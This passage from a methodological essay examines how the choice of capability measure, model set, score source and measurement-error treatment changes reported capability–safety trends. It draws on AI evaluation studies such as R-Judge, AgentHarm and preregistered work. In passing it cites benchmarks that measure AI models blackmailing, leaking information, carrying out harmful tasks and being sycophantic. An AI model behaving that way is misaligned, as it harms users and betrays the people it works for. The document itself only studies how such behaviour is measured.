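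The definitions explain most of this. Specificity measures only how readily a model labels records "safe", so a model that labelled every record "safe" would score 1. o3-mini scored 0.97, while Llama-3.1-8B, which labelled almost every record unsafe, scored 0.04. A model's tendency to favour one answer may have little to do with its knowledge.

F1 has the opposite fault. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

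F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.69. This is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five distinguish between safe and unsafe records to some extent. Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any model that gives every record the same label, which makes it the best of the four scores for measuring whether a model can tell safe records from unsafe ones.

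A team that had fixed MMLU as its capability measure months earlier could still report specificity to present R-Judge as independent of capability, or F1 to dismiss it as a capability test. The choice of R-Judge score also affects another comparison in the study, between R-Judge scores and how well 18 models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, after adjustment for capability. The correlation is 0.41 with specificity, 0.19 with balanced accuracy, −0.29 with F1 and −0.46 with recall. None of these is statistically significant, but a careless reader could draw opposite conclusions from the specificity and recall results.

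Which kind of good behaviour a study measures matters just as much. The study's capability score correlates at 0.60 with success on retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 0.08 with refusing forbidden requests that use known tricks to get past a model's safeguards. For the 20 models with results on both of the first two outcomes, the difference between the correlations is about 1.0, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.48. "Safety falls as capability rises" could therefore summarise the result for blackmail and leaks but would be misleading for refusals, even though the capability score is the same.

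Decisions about which answers or models count can have a similar effect. *AI Revealed Preferences* measures incoherence partly by how often a model prefers one task to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. For tasks taken from real occupations, more capable models do this less often, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.63 on the six alternative capability measures. But some models strongly favour an option because of its position, first or second. When Wang, Lobanova and colleagues left out the seven models with the strongest position bias, the correlation with the main capability index was only −0.25 (p = 0.42).

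They prefer the result for all 20 models, because a model whose choices depend on the order of the options really is inconsistent. The argument is reasonable, but it means the trend partly reflects sensitivity to order, and changing the capability measure would not have revealed this.

### The same benchmark from two sources

Wang, Han and colleagues also changed the source of their capability scores during the study. They began with the MMLU and GPQA results that developers publish, then replaced them with scores from their own runs, in which they gave every model the same questions in the same way.

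One of their planned checks depended on this change. They combined the two capability scores and three safety scores in a principal component analysis, and required MMLU to have a weight of at least 0.6 in the first component. The weight was 0.42 with the developers' MMLU figures, so the check would have failed. They got 0.74 with their own MMLU figures, so it passed.

Uniform measurements are clearly better, for a reason unrelated to the result, and the researchers report both weights. But a team that preferred the first result could have defended the published figures as official and easy to verify. Specifying only "MMLU", without a source for the scores, would have allowed either choice.

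### Trends that disappear with more models

A trend can disappear when the set of models changes, even if the capability measure and the outcome stay the same. R-Judge specificity had a rank correlation of 0.85 with MMLU on the first nine models that Wang, Han and colleagues tested, but only 0.16 on 20 models. Many researchers would have stopped at nine, because a correlation of 0.85 with that many models has a p-value of about 0.004.

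Chance alone probably does not explain so large a fall. An approximate 95% interval around the first result runs from 0.43 to 0.97, well above the later figure. However, such intervals assume that the models are a random sample, and teams usually start with models that are cheap, popular or easy to access. These models may resemble one another in ways that models added later do not.

A second early result was weaker from the start and disappeared when more models were tested. The correlation between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. The seven-model result had seemed to show that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were also more likely to carry out harmful tasks.

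With seven models, a correlation of −0.64 has a p-value of about 0.12, so the trade-off was never statistically significant. The researchers drew random groups of seven from their 18 models and found a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction in a quarter of the groups. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would correlate that strongly about 27% of the time. The other three R-Judge scores don't show the trade-off on the 18 models either. Their correlations with AgentHarm safety range from −0.05 to −0.29.

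The early pattern was also easy to believe because capability directly affects AgentHarm scores. The benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models in the group, has the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89.

Even with 18 models, the result depends on which developers are included. The correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.02, but removing one developer at a time gives values from −0.22 to 0.39. In a larger set of models, the researchers computed the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks separately for each developer. It ranges from −1.00 for four Mistral models to 0.71 for five Anthropic models. Correlations from four or five models are very imprecise, but they show how easily the mix of developers could produce a trend in the combined data.

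If the list of models isn't fixed in advance, a team can stop at nine models when the trend looks good and continue to 20 when it doesn't. Testing the result on a second capability measure offers little protection, because a chance trend with MMLU scores will often appear with GPQA scores as well. The team can prevent this by fixing the list of models, or at least a rule for when to stop adding them, at the same time as the capability measure.

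### Why rules written in advance were not enough

Wang, Han and colleagues wrote rules before each stage of data collection but treated everything as exploratory, for two separate reasons. A less cautious team might have called the later stages preregistered.

Outsiders can't check the study's dates. The authors typed the date headings in their protocol files themselves, and the dates in the data files are fixed values in the program that ran the tests rather than clock readings. The team's own records place the last expansion of the study between 7 and 12 July 2026, but nothing in the public files confirms this.

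The second reason would remain even with perfect time stamps, because each stage responded to the one before. The sequence was as follows:

1. On the original 21 models, capability had a correlation of about −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. After adjustment for capability, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of 0.41 with the same outcome on the 18 models that had results on three of the four safety benchmarks.
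2. A note of 7 July set out a test on eight further models. The adjusted correlation had to stay above 0.30 for the R-Judge comparison to continue. It fell to 0.23 on the 25 models with usable results, so the team ran R-Judge on no more models.
3. The new models had also weakened the correlation with capability. After seeing this, the team wrote a second note on 9 July. It named 17 more models, allowed exclusions only for technical failures, and predicted that the correlation across all the models would lie between −0.20 and 0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44.
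4. The correlation on 40 models was −0.16. This was inside the predicted range, but its interval ran from −0.54 to 0.22 and so still included −0.44.

The prediction in the third step was a less demanding test than it looks. The combined set included the original 21 models and the six from the first July stage, so the team had already seen more than half of the data when it made the prediction. The team describes the outcome as a check on how the result varies with the models, not as independent confirmation.

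They also report the stages separately, which is more informative. The correlation was −0.45 for the original models, 0.54 for the six models of the first July stage and 0.01 for the 13 of the second. Only the last group was new when the team wrote its second note. A registered plan to test only those 13 models could have produced a confirmatory result, though an imprecise one, because with 13 models a correlation of 0.01 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.54 to 0.56.

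## Registered studies with the capability measure fixed in advance

Outsiders couldn't check when Wang, Han and colleagues wrote their rules. Four studies from 2026 have stronger records of their plans. Between them, they fixed a capability scale, a threshold for a verdict, a rule for interpreting growth rates, and the choice of future models. No team repeated its study with a free choice of measure, so how many false findings the fixed rules prevented is unknown. The studies can show which decisions a plan settled, which it missed, and what the researchers did when a result broke a rule.

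### A fixed scale for distance from the frontier

To measure how far the models in academic papers lag behind the best ones available, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, and kept 18,574 papers that evaluate named models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. They defined each paper's gap as

gap = ECI of the best model available when the tests ran − ECI of the best model the paper tested

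and took the scores from Epoch AI's snapshot of April 2026. They preferred the ECI to release date because date can't separate models launched together, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, which have clearly different scores.

The median gap between the frontier and the models in papers was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers with enough information to score, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the models in papers also improved, at roughly two-thirds of that pace.

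The plan specified that a clearly negative slope in the growth test would count against the researchers' thesis. The test of the median gap was much easier to pass. A paper can hardly test a model better than the best one available, so almost any large sample will have a median gap above zero. Gringras and Salahshoor call the rejection of a zero gap "near-tautologically true" and rely on the size of the gap instead.

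A third prediction, that papers with negative conclusions about AI had tested weaker models, failed. The estimated difference was −0.29 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20. A simpler regression that ignored differences between journals gave −0.77, with an interval entirely below zero. A team free to choose its regression after seeing the results could have reported the opposite of its prediction as a finding.

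### When a second scale gives zero

The median gap and its growth stayed positive on both secondary scales, Arena Elo and the Artificial Analysis index. Gringras and Salahshoor also measured tier lag, which is how far a tested model scores below a stronger one that its developer already offered. They compared each tested model with the best other model in its family, provided that it had a higher ECI, was available at the time of the tests, and came out within 90 days of the tested model. The median tier lag was 12.63 points on the ECI and 111.89 points on Arena Elo, but zero on the Artificial Analysis index.

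The zero matters because the researchers only counted siblings with a higher ECI, so every ECI difference had to be positive. Differences on the two secondary scales could have been zero or negative, which made those scales a better check on whether the siblings really were more capable. The two scales produced different results. Gringras and Salahshoor can't tell whether the zero comes from tied scores, from two models sharing one entry, or from a real difference between the scales. Incomplete coverage may also contribute, since Arena ratings cover 64% of the papers and the Artificial Analysis index covers 55%.

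The plan did not require any result to hold on every scale, so the ECI figure remains the registered one. The researchers now use it only to describe the lag in the 4,014 papers that had an eligible sibling.

Even that description depends on the release date recorded for GPT-4. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023 and GPT-4 from March 2023, which are exactly 90 days apart in the table of release dates. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which would put the pair outside the 90-day window. Correcting the date lowers the median tier lag from 12.63 to 8.54 points. A team that freezes its capability scores therefore needs to check the release dates in the same table just as carefully.

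### Assumptions behind the fixed scale

To find the best model available when a paper's tests ran, the researchers needed the date of the tests. Only 877 of the 4,757 full texts they could read for this purpose gave one. For the rest, the plan assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The plan also assigned papers that mention only "ChatGPT" to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Changing these assumptions moves the median gap a good deal:

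| Assumption | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| Registered rules | 10.45 |
| Tests on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Tests 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 scorable papers that state a test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" assigned to a model by the paper's date | 9.01 |

The registered estimate has a 95% interval from 10.31 to 10.45, which accounts only for uncertainty from sampling papers. Depending on the assumptions, the estimate ranges from about 3.5 to 15 points, and this wider range is a better guide to the size of the gap. The papers that state a date may also differ from the others in other ways, so dates alone may not explain the difference between 3.52 and 10.45.

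Gringras and Salahshoor list many departures from their plan. They replaced the registered model for extracting information from papers with a cheaper one, and added the search through full texts after registration. They also missed a stopping rule about identifying each paper's main model, which determines the capability score (ECI) the paper receives. The rule required two human coders to agree on the main model with a kappa of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The true figure was 0.681, but they carried on because their check at the time gave 0.896. They also left out a registered specification curve, which would have shown the combined effect of their assumptions.

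Gringras and Salahshoor say they chose their tests in advance to commit themselves before looking at the data. The only order of events they give is that they registered the plan before posting the preprint, whose first version appeared on 5 May 2026. The final figures must be later than the registration because they rely on the replacement model, but the team could still have calculated preliminary gaps before registering the plan.

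### A threshold missed by a tenth of a point

A plan can also fix how large a result must be to count. Zhu (2026) set such thresholds in *One Capability or Many?*, a study of whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything distinct from general capability. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026, where 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four imitate paid or agentic work, such as serving bank customers, and the other eight test abilities such as scientific knowledge and following instructions.

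The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance (9.53 out of 12), slightly more than in the two groups of models that Ren and colleagues analysed. To decide how many components were real, Zhu compared the variance of each one with a threshold set by its counterpart in random data of the same size. The first was far above its threshold of 1.79, but the second, at 0.91, was below its threshold of 1.57. By this rule, the twelve benchmarks measure one main dimension, which supports using a composite for claims about general capability.

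That dimension is closely tied to time. A curve based on release date alone explained about half the variation in the models' scores on the leading factor, a close relative of the first component that leaves out whatever is specific to single benchmarks. Zhu predicted that removing the effect of release date would sharply reduce the factor's dominance, and tested this in three steps:

1. Measure the leading factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common.
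2. Subtract from each benchmark score the part that a straight line through release date predicts.
3. Repeat the factor analysis on what remains, and see whether the share has fallen by at least 15 percentage points.

The share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. Zhu reported that the result did not meet the threshold, although two other versions of the analysis did:

| Models analysed | Drop in the leading factor's share | Meets the 15-point threshold? |
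|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations (main analysis) | 14.9 points | No |
| 89 base models, one configuration each | 24.1 points | Yes |
| 58 models with known training compute | 16.5 points | Yes |

An author without a fixed threshold could have called 14.9 points a large drop, or presented one of the other rows as the main result, and easily defended either choice. Because the threshold was fixed, Zhu could not claim a positive verdict, and the paper states the failure in its main results.

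The plan's unit of analysis was the base model, but Zhu switched to configurations for the main analysis. The prediction would have passed if the study had followed its plan. Zhu defends configurations as the more conservative choice and notes that they give a slightly larger sample. Zhu calls the base-model analysis the plan's robustness check in one place, but its primary analysis in the list of deviations. The switch worked against the prediction, so it doesn't look like a search for a better result. But a different author could use the same freedom to turn a failure into a success, so a threshold offers little protection if the cases it applies to can change.

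Zhu also based the 15-point threshold on a mistaken reading of an earlier study, in which a similar correction seemed to have lowered a factor's share from 72% to 41%. Zhu disclosed the mistake but kept the threshold. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data can't distinguish a drop of 14.9 points from one of 15, or even from zero. The interval is more informative than the verdict, and researchers can commit to reporting it in advance as easily as they can set a threshold.

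Zhu's records indicate that the plan was saved at 14:18 UTC on 6 July, about an hour before the leaderboard was captured at 15:17 and the first analysis was produced at 15:23. These times come from Zhu's own working environment, and Zhu deposited the plan on the Open Science Framework only afterwards. The leaderboard was also public before the plan existed, so anyone who followed the field would have had some idea of how the benchmark scores correlated.

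### A verdict that depends on an unfixed method

Zhu also tested whether the work benchmarks contain information that a single index misses. Zhu predicted scores on each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven benchmarks, first using their plain average and then using three factors. The plan required the three factors to predict better both overall, with an interval for the improvement that excluded zero, and on most of the four work benchmarks.

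The three factors passed with ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large coefficients. They explained 80.8% of the variation in the hidden scores, compared with 77.1% for the average. The mean squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. But with two methods based on decision trees, the three factors increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18.

The plan did not specify which method would determine the verdict. Zhu used ridge regression because it had the lowest prediction error, which is a reasonable criterion, and reported all four methods tried. But the prediction errors were the outcome of this test, so the choice depended on the results. The same result would have been stronger evidence if the plan had named ridge regression or specified that the most accurate method would be used.

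The two parts of the study have fairly consistent implications for choosing a capability measure. A single average captures most of the differences between models, even on benchmarks left out of it. Under the better-fitting methods, the three factors add a modest amount, which justifies reporting a second measure but does not suggest that the first is badly wrong. The strong link with release date is a more serious problem for comparisons across models, though Zhu points out that comparing models released at about the same time avoids it.

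### Why a growth rate needs a fixed axis

Some studies estimate how quickly an outcome grows with capability, and then the choice of axis can change the conclusion even if it leaves every model in the same order. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, studied the effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed safety standard. The framework describes this effort, called the alignment burden, as a power law:

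B(N) = a · N^α

Here N is a measure of capability, a is a constant and α is the exponent. If the resources available for safety grow in proportion to N, the burden becomes easier to meet as models grow when α is below 1, but eventually exceeds those resources when α is above 1.

Canale describes two measurements as preregistered. The first reanalysed public data on Pythia models (a family of open research models) that had been trained to resist inputs designed to fool them. Because the data were already public, the plan could only be fixed before the analysis. The second was a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using one training recipe at every size.

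| Problem to correct | Exponent | Effort for a tenfold increase in N |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs designed to fool the model (Pythia) | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| False answers (Qwen2.5) | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Risky stated dispositions (Qwen2.5) | 0.48 | 3.0 times |
| Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear (Qwen2.5) | 0.89 | 7.8 times |

Under the pilot's rule, false answers and risky dispositions counted as problems where scale helps. Sycophancy was undetermined, although its estimated exponent of 0.89 was below 1. Two extra training runs on the largest model lowered that estimate to 0.83, and Canale reports both figures but still treats sycophancy as undetermined. Under a rule based only on the best estimate, sycophancy would have counted as a third problem where scale helps.

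All these conclusions depend on what N stands for. Developers who follow the usual method for efficient training increase a model's parameters and training data at the same rate, so training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. An exponent of 1.2 measured against parameters then becomes 0.6 measured against compute. The burden therefore outgrows safety resources that grow in proportion to parameters, but not those that grow in proportion to compute. More generally, Canale points out that the dividing line of 1 moves when the budget grows at a different rate from N. A plan therefore has to fix both the capability axis and the budget.

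Most composite indices have no natural zero, so they suit this kind of study poorly. If the burden doubles between an ECI of 130 and an ECI of 150, a power law through those two points has an exponent of about 4.8. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, every correlation would stay the same, but the exponent would fall to about 1.4. Parameter count and training compute avoid this problem because they have a true zero, but they miss improvements from better data or methods.

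Fixing the capability measure in advance doesn't make it safe to extend the trend to larger models. Canale proves that when a burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents, its overall exponent rises with scale. Suppose two kinds of failure need equal effort in a small model and have exponents of 0.5 and 1.2. The combined exponent starts at 0.85 but is about 1.17 in a model 100 times larger, so a trend that looked manageable has become unfavourable. In the Qwen2.5 pilot, the slopes for false answers and risky dispositions rose towards 1 at the larger sizes. Canale makes no claim about which pattern holds for current frontier models.

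### Registering before the models exist

In every study so far, the models were available before the analysis was registered, so a registry entry can't prove that nobody had already run the analysis. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure. A team develops its method on current models, registers it with a rule for choosing a future model, and runs the decisive test on the first model released after registration that satisfies the rule.

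One study addressed the concern that researchers who use a language model to label data may adjust its instructions until they get the result they want. It measured this with two tasks in which the correct result was no effect. In the first, models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots were widely available. In the second, models read food diaries that 100 people had kept for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. On average, neither day was lower.

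Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations, varying the instructions, the randomness of the answers, and whether the model saw items one at a time or in groups of ten. They counted a false effect when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as lower in at least 53% of the diaries. They tested 14 models this way, then registered the configurations, the thresholds and the rule for choosing models on 25 March 2026. The rule included general conversational models from four developers and excluded small and specialised versions.

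The first eligible model was Grok 4.20, with a listed release date of 31 March. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on GPT 5.4, the newest model before the registration, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, including five later releases, false effects did not carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases with the reviews and 32 of 44 with the food diaries.

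Committing to a configuration provided the protection, not waiting for a better model. In the published results, Grok 4.20 produced false effects in five of the 22 combinations of task and configuration, and four of those five had been harmless on GPT 5.4. A researcher who waited for Grok 4.20 and then searched freely could have found any of these false effects. Four of the six models released after the registration produced a false effect in at least one configuration.

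To check that the safeguard did not also suppress real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often. The next model detected these effects about as often as a repeat test of the same model did.

### How much one new model can confirm

The six-out-of-seven result comes from only one new model. If the seven configurations were independent, the 95% interval for the share that fail to carry over would run from about 49% to 97%. The true uncertainty is larger because they are not independent. All seven compare the same two models, and some differ only in how randomly the model answers.

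Thomas and colleagues disclose that their starting model, GPT 5.4, was not on their registered list of pilot models because it came out shortly before the registration. They say this doesn't affect the confirmatory analysis, but all seven false effects in that analysis come from GPT 5.4. In the published results, the next most recent model, GPT 5.3 Chat, had five false effects. None of them carried over to Grok 4.20, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the unlisted model.

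Chance explains a good part of the result with the food diaries. A model that labelled 100 diaries at random would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. A false effect of this kind would disappear on the next attempt about 69% of the time, which is close to the observed 73%. Only two of the diary results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. They chose the lower threshold of 53% so that 100 diaries could reveal small shifts, but it also counts many chance results as effects. Chance is a less likely explanation for the review results, because random guessing would label about half the reviews as AI-written, and most models labelled almost none.

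The study fixed labelling methods and a rule for choosing models, but not a capability measure. A team could adapt the idea by registering a trend and testing it on models that don't exist yet. There is a precedent for predicting results from benchmark scores. Zhu describes how Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) condensed a table of scores into a few principal components that predicted models' performance on other tasks, including agentic ones. A registered version would publish the fitted line and its range of predictions before the next model is released.

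One new model would rarely settle whether the trend is real. Suppose a team finds a correlation of 0.50 across 20 models, and the next model's capability is two standard deviations above their average. The fitted line predicts an outcome one standard deviation above average, with a 95% range from 1.1 below average to 3.1 above it. Even if capability were unrelated to the outcome, the new model would fall within that range about 86% of the time. Six new models would provide a better test, but their correlation would have to reach 0.81 to be significant.

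The 20 models in the study by Thomas and colleagues came out over 293 days, so a team collecting 20 new models from the same four developers would wait about ten months. The Artificial Analysis index went through several versions in less time than that. The team can't fix scores in advance for models that don't exist, so its plan has to fix the rule for scoring them: the measure, the reasoning setting, how soon after release to take the score, and what to do when the publisher changes the test. Thomas and colleagues set a useful standard for their own rule, that a stranger reading the plan should be able to decide whether any new model qualifies. The stranger should also be able to work out the model's capability score.

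## What a score fixed without the outcome costs

Even a rule clear enough for a stranger to apply produces a capability score with some error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats an AI capability as a construct, meaning a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. A benchmark score is an estimate of it, and different questions or a different prompt would give a somewhat different estimate. A score fixed in advance keeps whatever error it had when it was fixed. Random errors in the scores make trends look flatter than they are, and one standard method of allowing for these errors flattens trends further if it leaves out the outcome.

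### How random error flattens a trend

Suppose deception rises by 2 percentage points for each point of true capability. The models with the highest scores were partly lucky, so their true capability is closer to the average than their scores suggest, and so is their deception. The models with the lowest scores were partly unlucky, so they too are closer to the average than they appear. These errors spread the points out horizontally without moving them vertically, so the fitted line is flatter and rises by less than 2 percentage points for each point of measured capability.

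The reliability ratio determines how much flatter it becomes:

λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of true capability across the models and σ² is the variance of the errors. If the errors are unrelated to true capability and to the outcome, the expected slope is λ times the true slope, and the correlation is about √λ times what it would be with perfect scores. With a standard deviation of 10 points for true capability and 5 points for the errors, λ is 100/125, or 0.8, so the slope of 2 shrinks to 1.6 and a correlation of 0.60 to 0.54. Random error in the deception rates would also weaken the correlation but not bias the slope.

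The ratio depends on the models studied as well as the benchmark. If the team studies only leading models, whose true capability has a standard deviation of 4 points, the same errors give a λ of 16/41, or 0.39, and the slope falls to 0.78. A benchmark that works well across several years of models can therefore be a poor measure for comparing this year's best models.

Averaging repeated measurements helps if they differ only by chance. Four runs with independent errors would cut the error variance from 25 to 6.25 and raise λ from 0.8 to 0.94. But some differences between runs are not due to chance. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested two small models on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 science questions. Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, and led by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two formats puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead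 by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni decide before the analysis to average over the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options, but to report results separately for any setting that researchers would name in a paper, such as the number of examples.

A team can also correct for the flattening by dividing the observed correlation by √(λx·λy), where λx and λy are the reliabilities of the capability score and the outcome. This would work if the reliabilities were known exactly (0.54/√0.8 is 0.60), but they are estimates. When Li and Ni applied the formula to two difficulty scores for training images, it gave impossible correlations, beyond 1 or −1, in 70 of 100 image classes, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero. Their safer version corrects only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and uses the upper ends of their confidence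 intervals in the formula. It more than halved the error in simulations with 500 cases. With only 20 models, the reliability estimates will usually be much less precise, so a team should report any corrected correlation beside the uncorrected one.

### A price index built on estimated capability

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a registered study, shows how large these effects can be. It measured how quickly the price of using AI models fell between January 2025 and July 2026, holding quality constant. An index that follows each model's own list price fell by only 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%. It misses most of the improvement because developers tend to launch better models at about the same price as the models they surpass.

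Zhu therefore needed a capability score for every model, and estimated one from 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. If model m scores s on benchmark k, as a proportion, then

log(s / (1 − s)) = a(θ − d) + error

This is the same curve as the ECI's, where θ is the model's capability and d and a are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. GPQA Diamond sets the scale, with a = 1 and d = 0, so a score of 75% there corresponds to a θ of about 1.1. Given the typical error, a model with that capability could easily score anywhere from 66% to 82%.

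Few benchmarks cover both old and new models, so the scale depends on the ones that do, called anchors. Zhu chose them by a rule fixed before estimation. An anchor needed at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024, and its scores for models released after that date had to have a standard deviation of at least 0.10, which excluded saturated benchmarks. Ten benchmarks qualified. Zhu fitted them first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. The rule prevented anyone from picking anchors by their effect on prices, but it also meant any defect in an anchor would spread through the whole scale.

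The price index comes from a regression of log price on capability and month:

log p = α + βθ + δₜ + error

The month effects, δₜ, form an index of log price at constant capability. Each month, the index changes by the change in average log price minus β times the change in average capability. In the registered analysis, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, while the estimated slope implies that their capability gains alone would have raised it by 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%. If error makes β too small, the analysis understates how fast the price fell.

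### Three ways to treat the error

The registered analysis used plausible values, a technique from educational testing. Zhu drew 20 random capability values for each model from the range that its benchmark scores allow, instead of using a single score. Zhu then computed the index once for each set of draws, averaged the results, and widened the interval to reflect how much they differed, so that it includes the uncertainty about capability.

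However, the plausible values were drawn using only benchmark scores, so their random variation was unrelated to price. This variation spread the models out along the capability axis and flattened the slope, as measurement error does. Across the 18 regressions behind the index, the slope with plausible values was a median of 0.61 times the slope with single best estimates.

Regression calibration treats the error differently. It replaces each score with the expected true value given that score:

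calibrated score = μ + λ(score − μ)

where μ is the average capability of comparable models. In the example with λ = 0.8, calibration moves every score a fifth of the way towards the average. The narrower spread raises the slope from 1.6 back to 2. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* notes that a researcher without validation data can apply the method by assuming a value for the error variance.

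In Zhu's main version, μ is the average for models first priced in the same month, and each model has its own λ. The variance of true capability around that average is 0.275. A model with the median standard error, 0.135, has a λ of 0.275/(0.275 + 0.135²), or about 0.94, so calibration hardly changes its score. At the largest standard error, 3.337, λ is about 0.02, so the calibrated score depends almost entirely on the average. The leading models have the smallest errors because evaluators test them on more benchmarks. A study that adds old or obscure models to widen its range may therefore be adding its least reliable scores.

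The table gives results for both treatments and for using the best estimates as if they had no error. The last column leaves out six suspect anchors.

| Treatment of error | Median slope, all anchors | Yearly log fall, all anchors (95% interval) | Yearly log fall, six anchors removed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (registered) | 0.56 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
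| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimates | 1.00 | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

With all the anchors, other choices of μ give calibrated results between 0.63 and 0.79. The table's full range, 0.34 to 0.89, means that prices fall by 29% to 59% a year.

In the simple case, calibrated scores give a steeper slope than uncorrected scores, but here they give a shallower one. At least one assumption of the simple case therefore probably fails in these data. For example, price may depend on a model's age as well as its capability. The calibrated slope may therefore not be the true slope, and 0.61 may not be the exact share of the true slope that remained. Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is right.

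Registration did not settle every choice. Zhu added regression calibration after the first public version of the paper, and moved the end of the period from August to July 2026 after seeing the August result. Including August gives a fall of 0.73 a year. Zhu had a good reason to drop it, because the August prices came from a different kind of source and the 203 models priced in both months had a median price change of zero. Dropping August also made the headline result less dramatic, so it doesn't look like a search for a large effect, but the August data did prompt the change.

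### The same ranking with different distances

Zhu's plan included an audit of the capability scale. The main test for contamination compared models released before and after each benchmark. It could be applied to only three of the ten anchors, because the other seven were older than nearly all the models. A second registered test compared the anchor scores of models with equal overall capability but different release years. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way showed a difference: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, GSM8K and three older tests of common sense and school science. Leaked questions could explain this, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

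Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six anchors. This roughly halved the estimated yearly fall in price, reducing it by 0.40 under regression calibration and by 0.51 with the best estimates. Yet the old and new scores for 496 models had a rank correlation of 0.998, which most researchers would take as proof that the change made no difference. The result shows how much the index depends on the six anchors, but it can't confirm that they are contaminated, because the audit itself was used to identify them as suspect.

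Rank correlation doesn't change when a new capability scale keeps the models in the same order, because it doesn't depend on the distances between their scores. Suppose four models have capability scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and outcomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40. If a new scale scores them 1, 2, 3 and 7, the rank correlation stays the same, but the slope of the best-fitting line falls from 10 to 4.6.

Stretching the whole scale evenly would not have changed the price index. Doubling every distance halves the slope and doubles the measured gain in capability, so their product stays the same. When Zhu removed the six anchors, the slope with the best estimates fell from 1.00 to 0.48, while the gain in average capability rose only from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. The new scale had moved some models closer together and others further apart.

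A rank correlation of 0.998 also allows more reordering than one might expect. Among 496 models, it corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) move of about nine places. Moves of that size are trivial across the whole list, but they would scramble the order of 20 neighboring models.

Any result stated in units of capability depends on the distances between scores. Examples include "two points more deception per index point" and the median lag of 10.45 ECI points that Gringras and Salahshoor found in published papers. Pearson's coefficient also depends on these distances, though less directly, while Spearman's does not.

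Converting to ranks late in the analysis doesn't always remove the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studies pairs of models and converts the variables to ranks before controlling for the capability gap within each pair. But the gaps come from the original scores, so revising the scale can change how the gaps rank even when the models stay in the same order. If three models score 40, 50 and 62, the gap between the top two is larger than the gap between the bottom two. If a revised scale moves only the top model, to 58, the gap between the top two becomes the smaller one.

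### Using the outcome without choosing by it

Plausible values flatten the slope because they leave out the outcome, and the standard remedy is to include it. Sterne, White and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research*, warn that imputing a missing predictor without using the outcome falsely weakens the association between the two. *Imputing missing covariate values for the Cox model* acknowledges that using the outcome may seem counter-intuitive but calls it essential. This advice appears to contradict the purpose of fixing capability scores before looking at the outcome.

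An example from D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler (2023), in *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model*, shows when the outcome belongs in the calculation. A predictor has a true slope of 2 on the outcome, but 37.5% of its values are missing. A researcher can fill each gap with a fixed best guess or with a random draw from the plausible values, and can use the outcome to do so or leave it out. Their setup implies these average slopes:

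| How the gaps are filled | Outcome left out | Outcome used |
|---|---|---|
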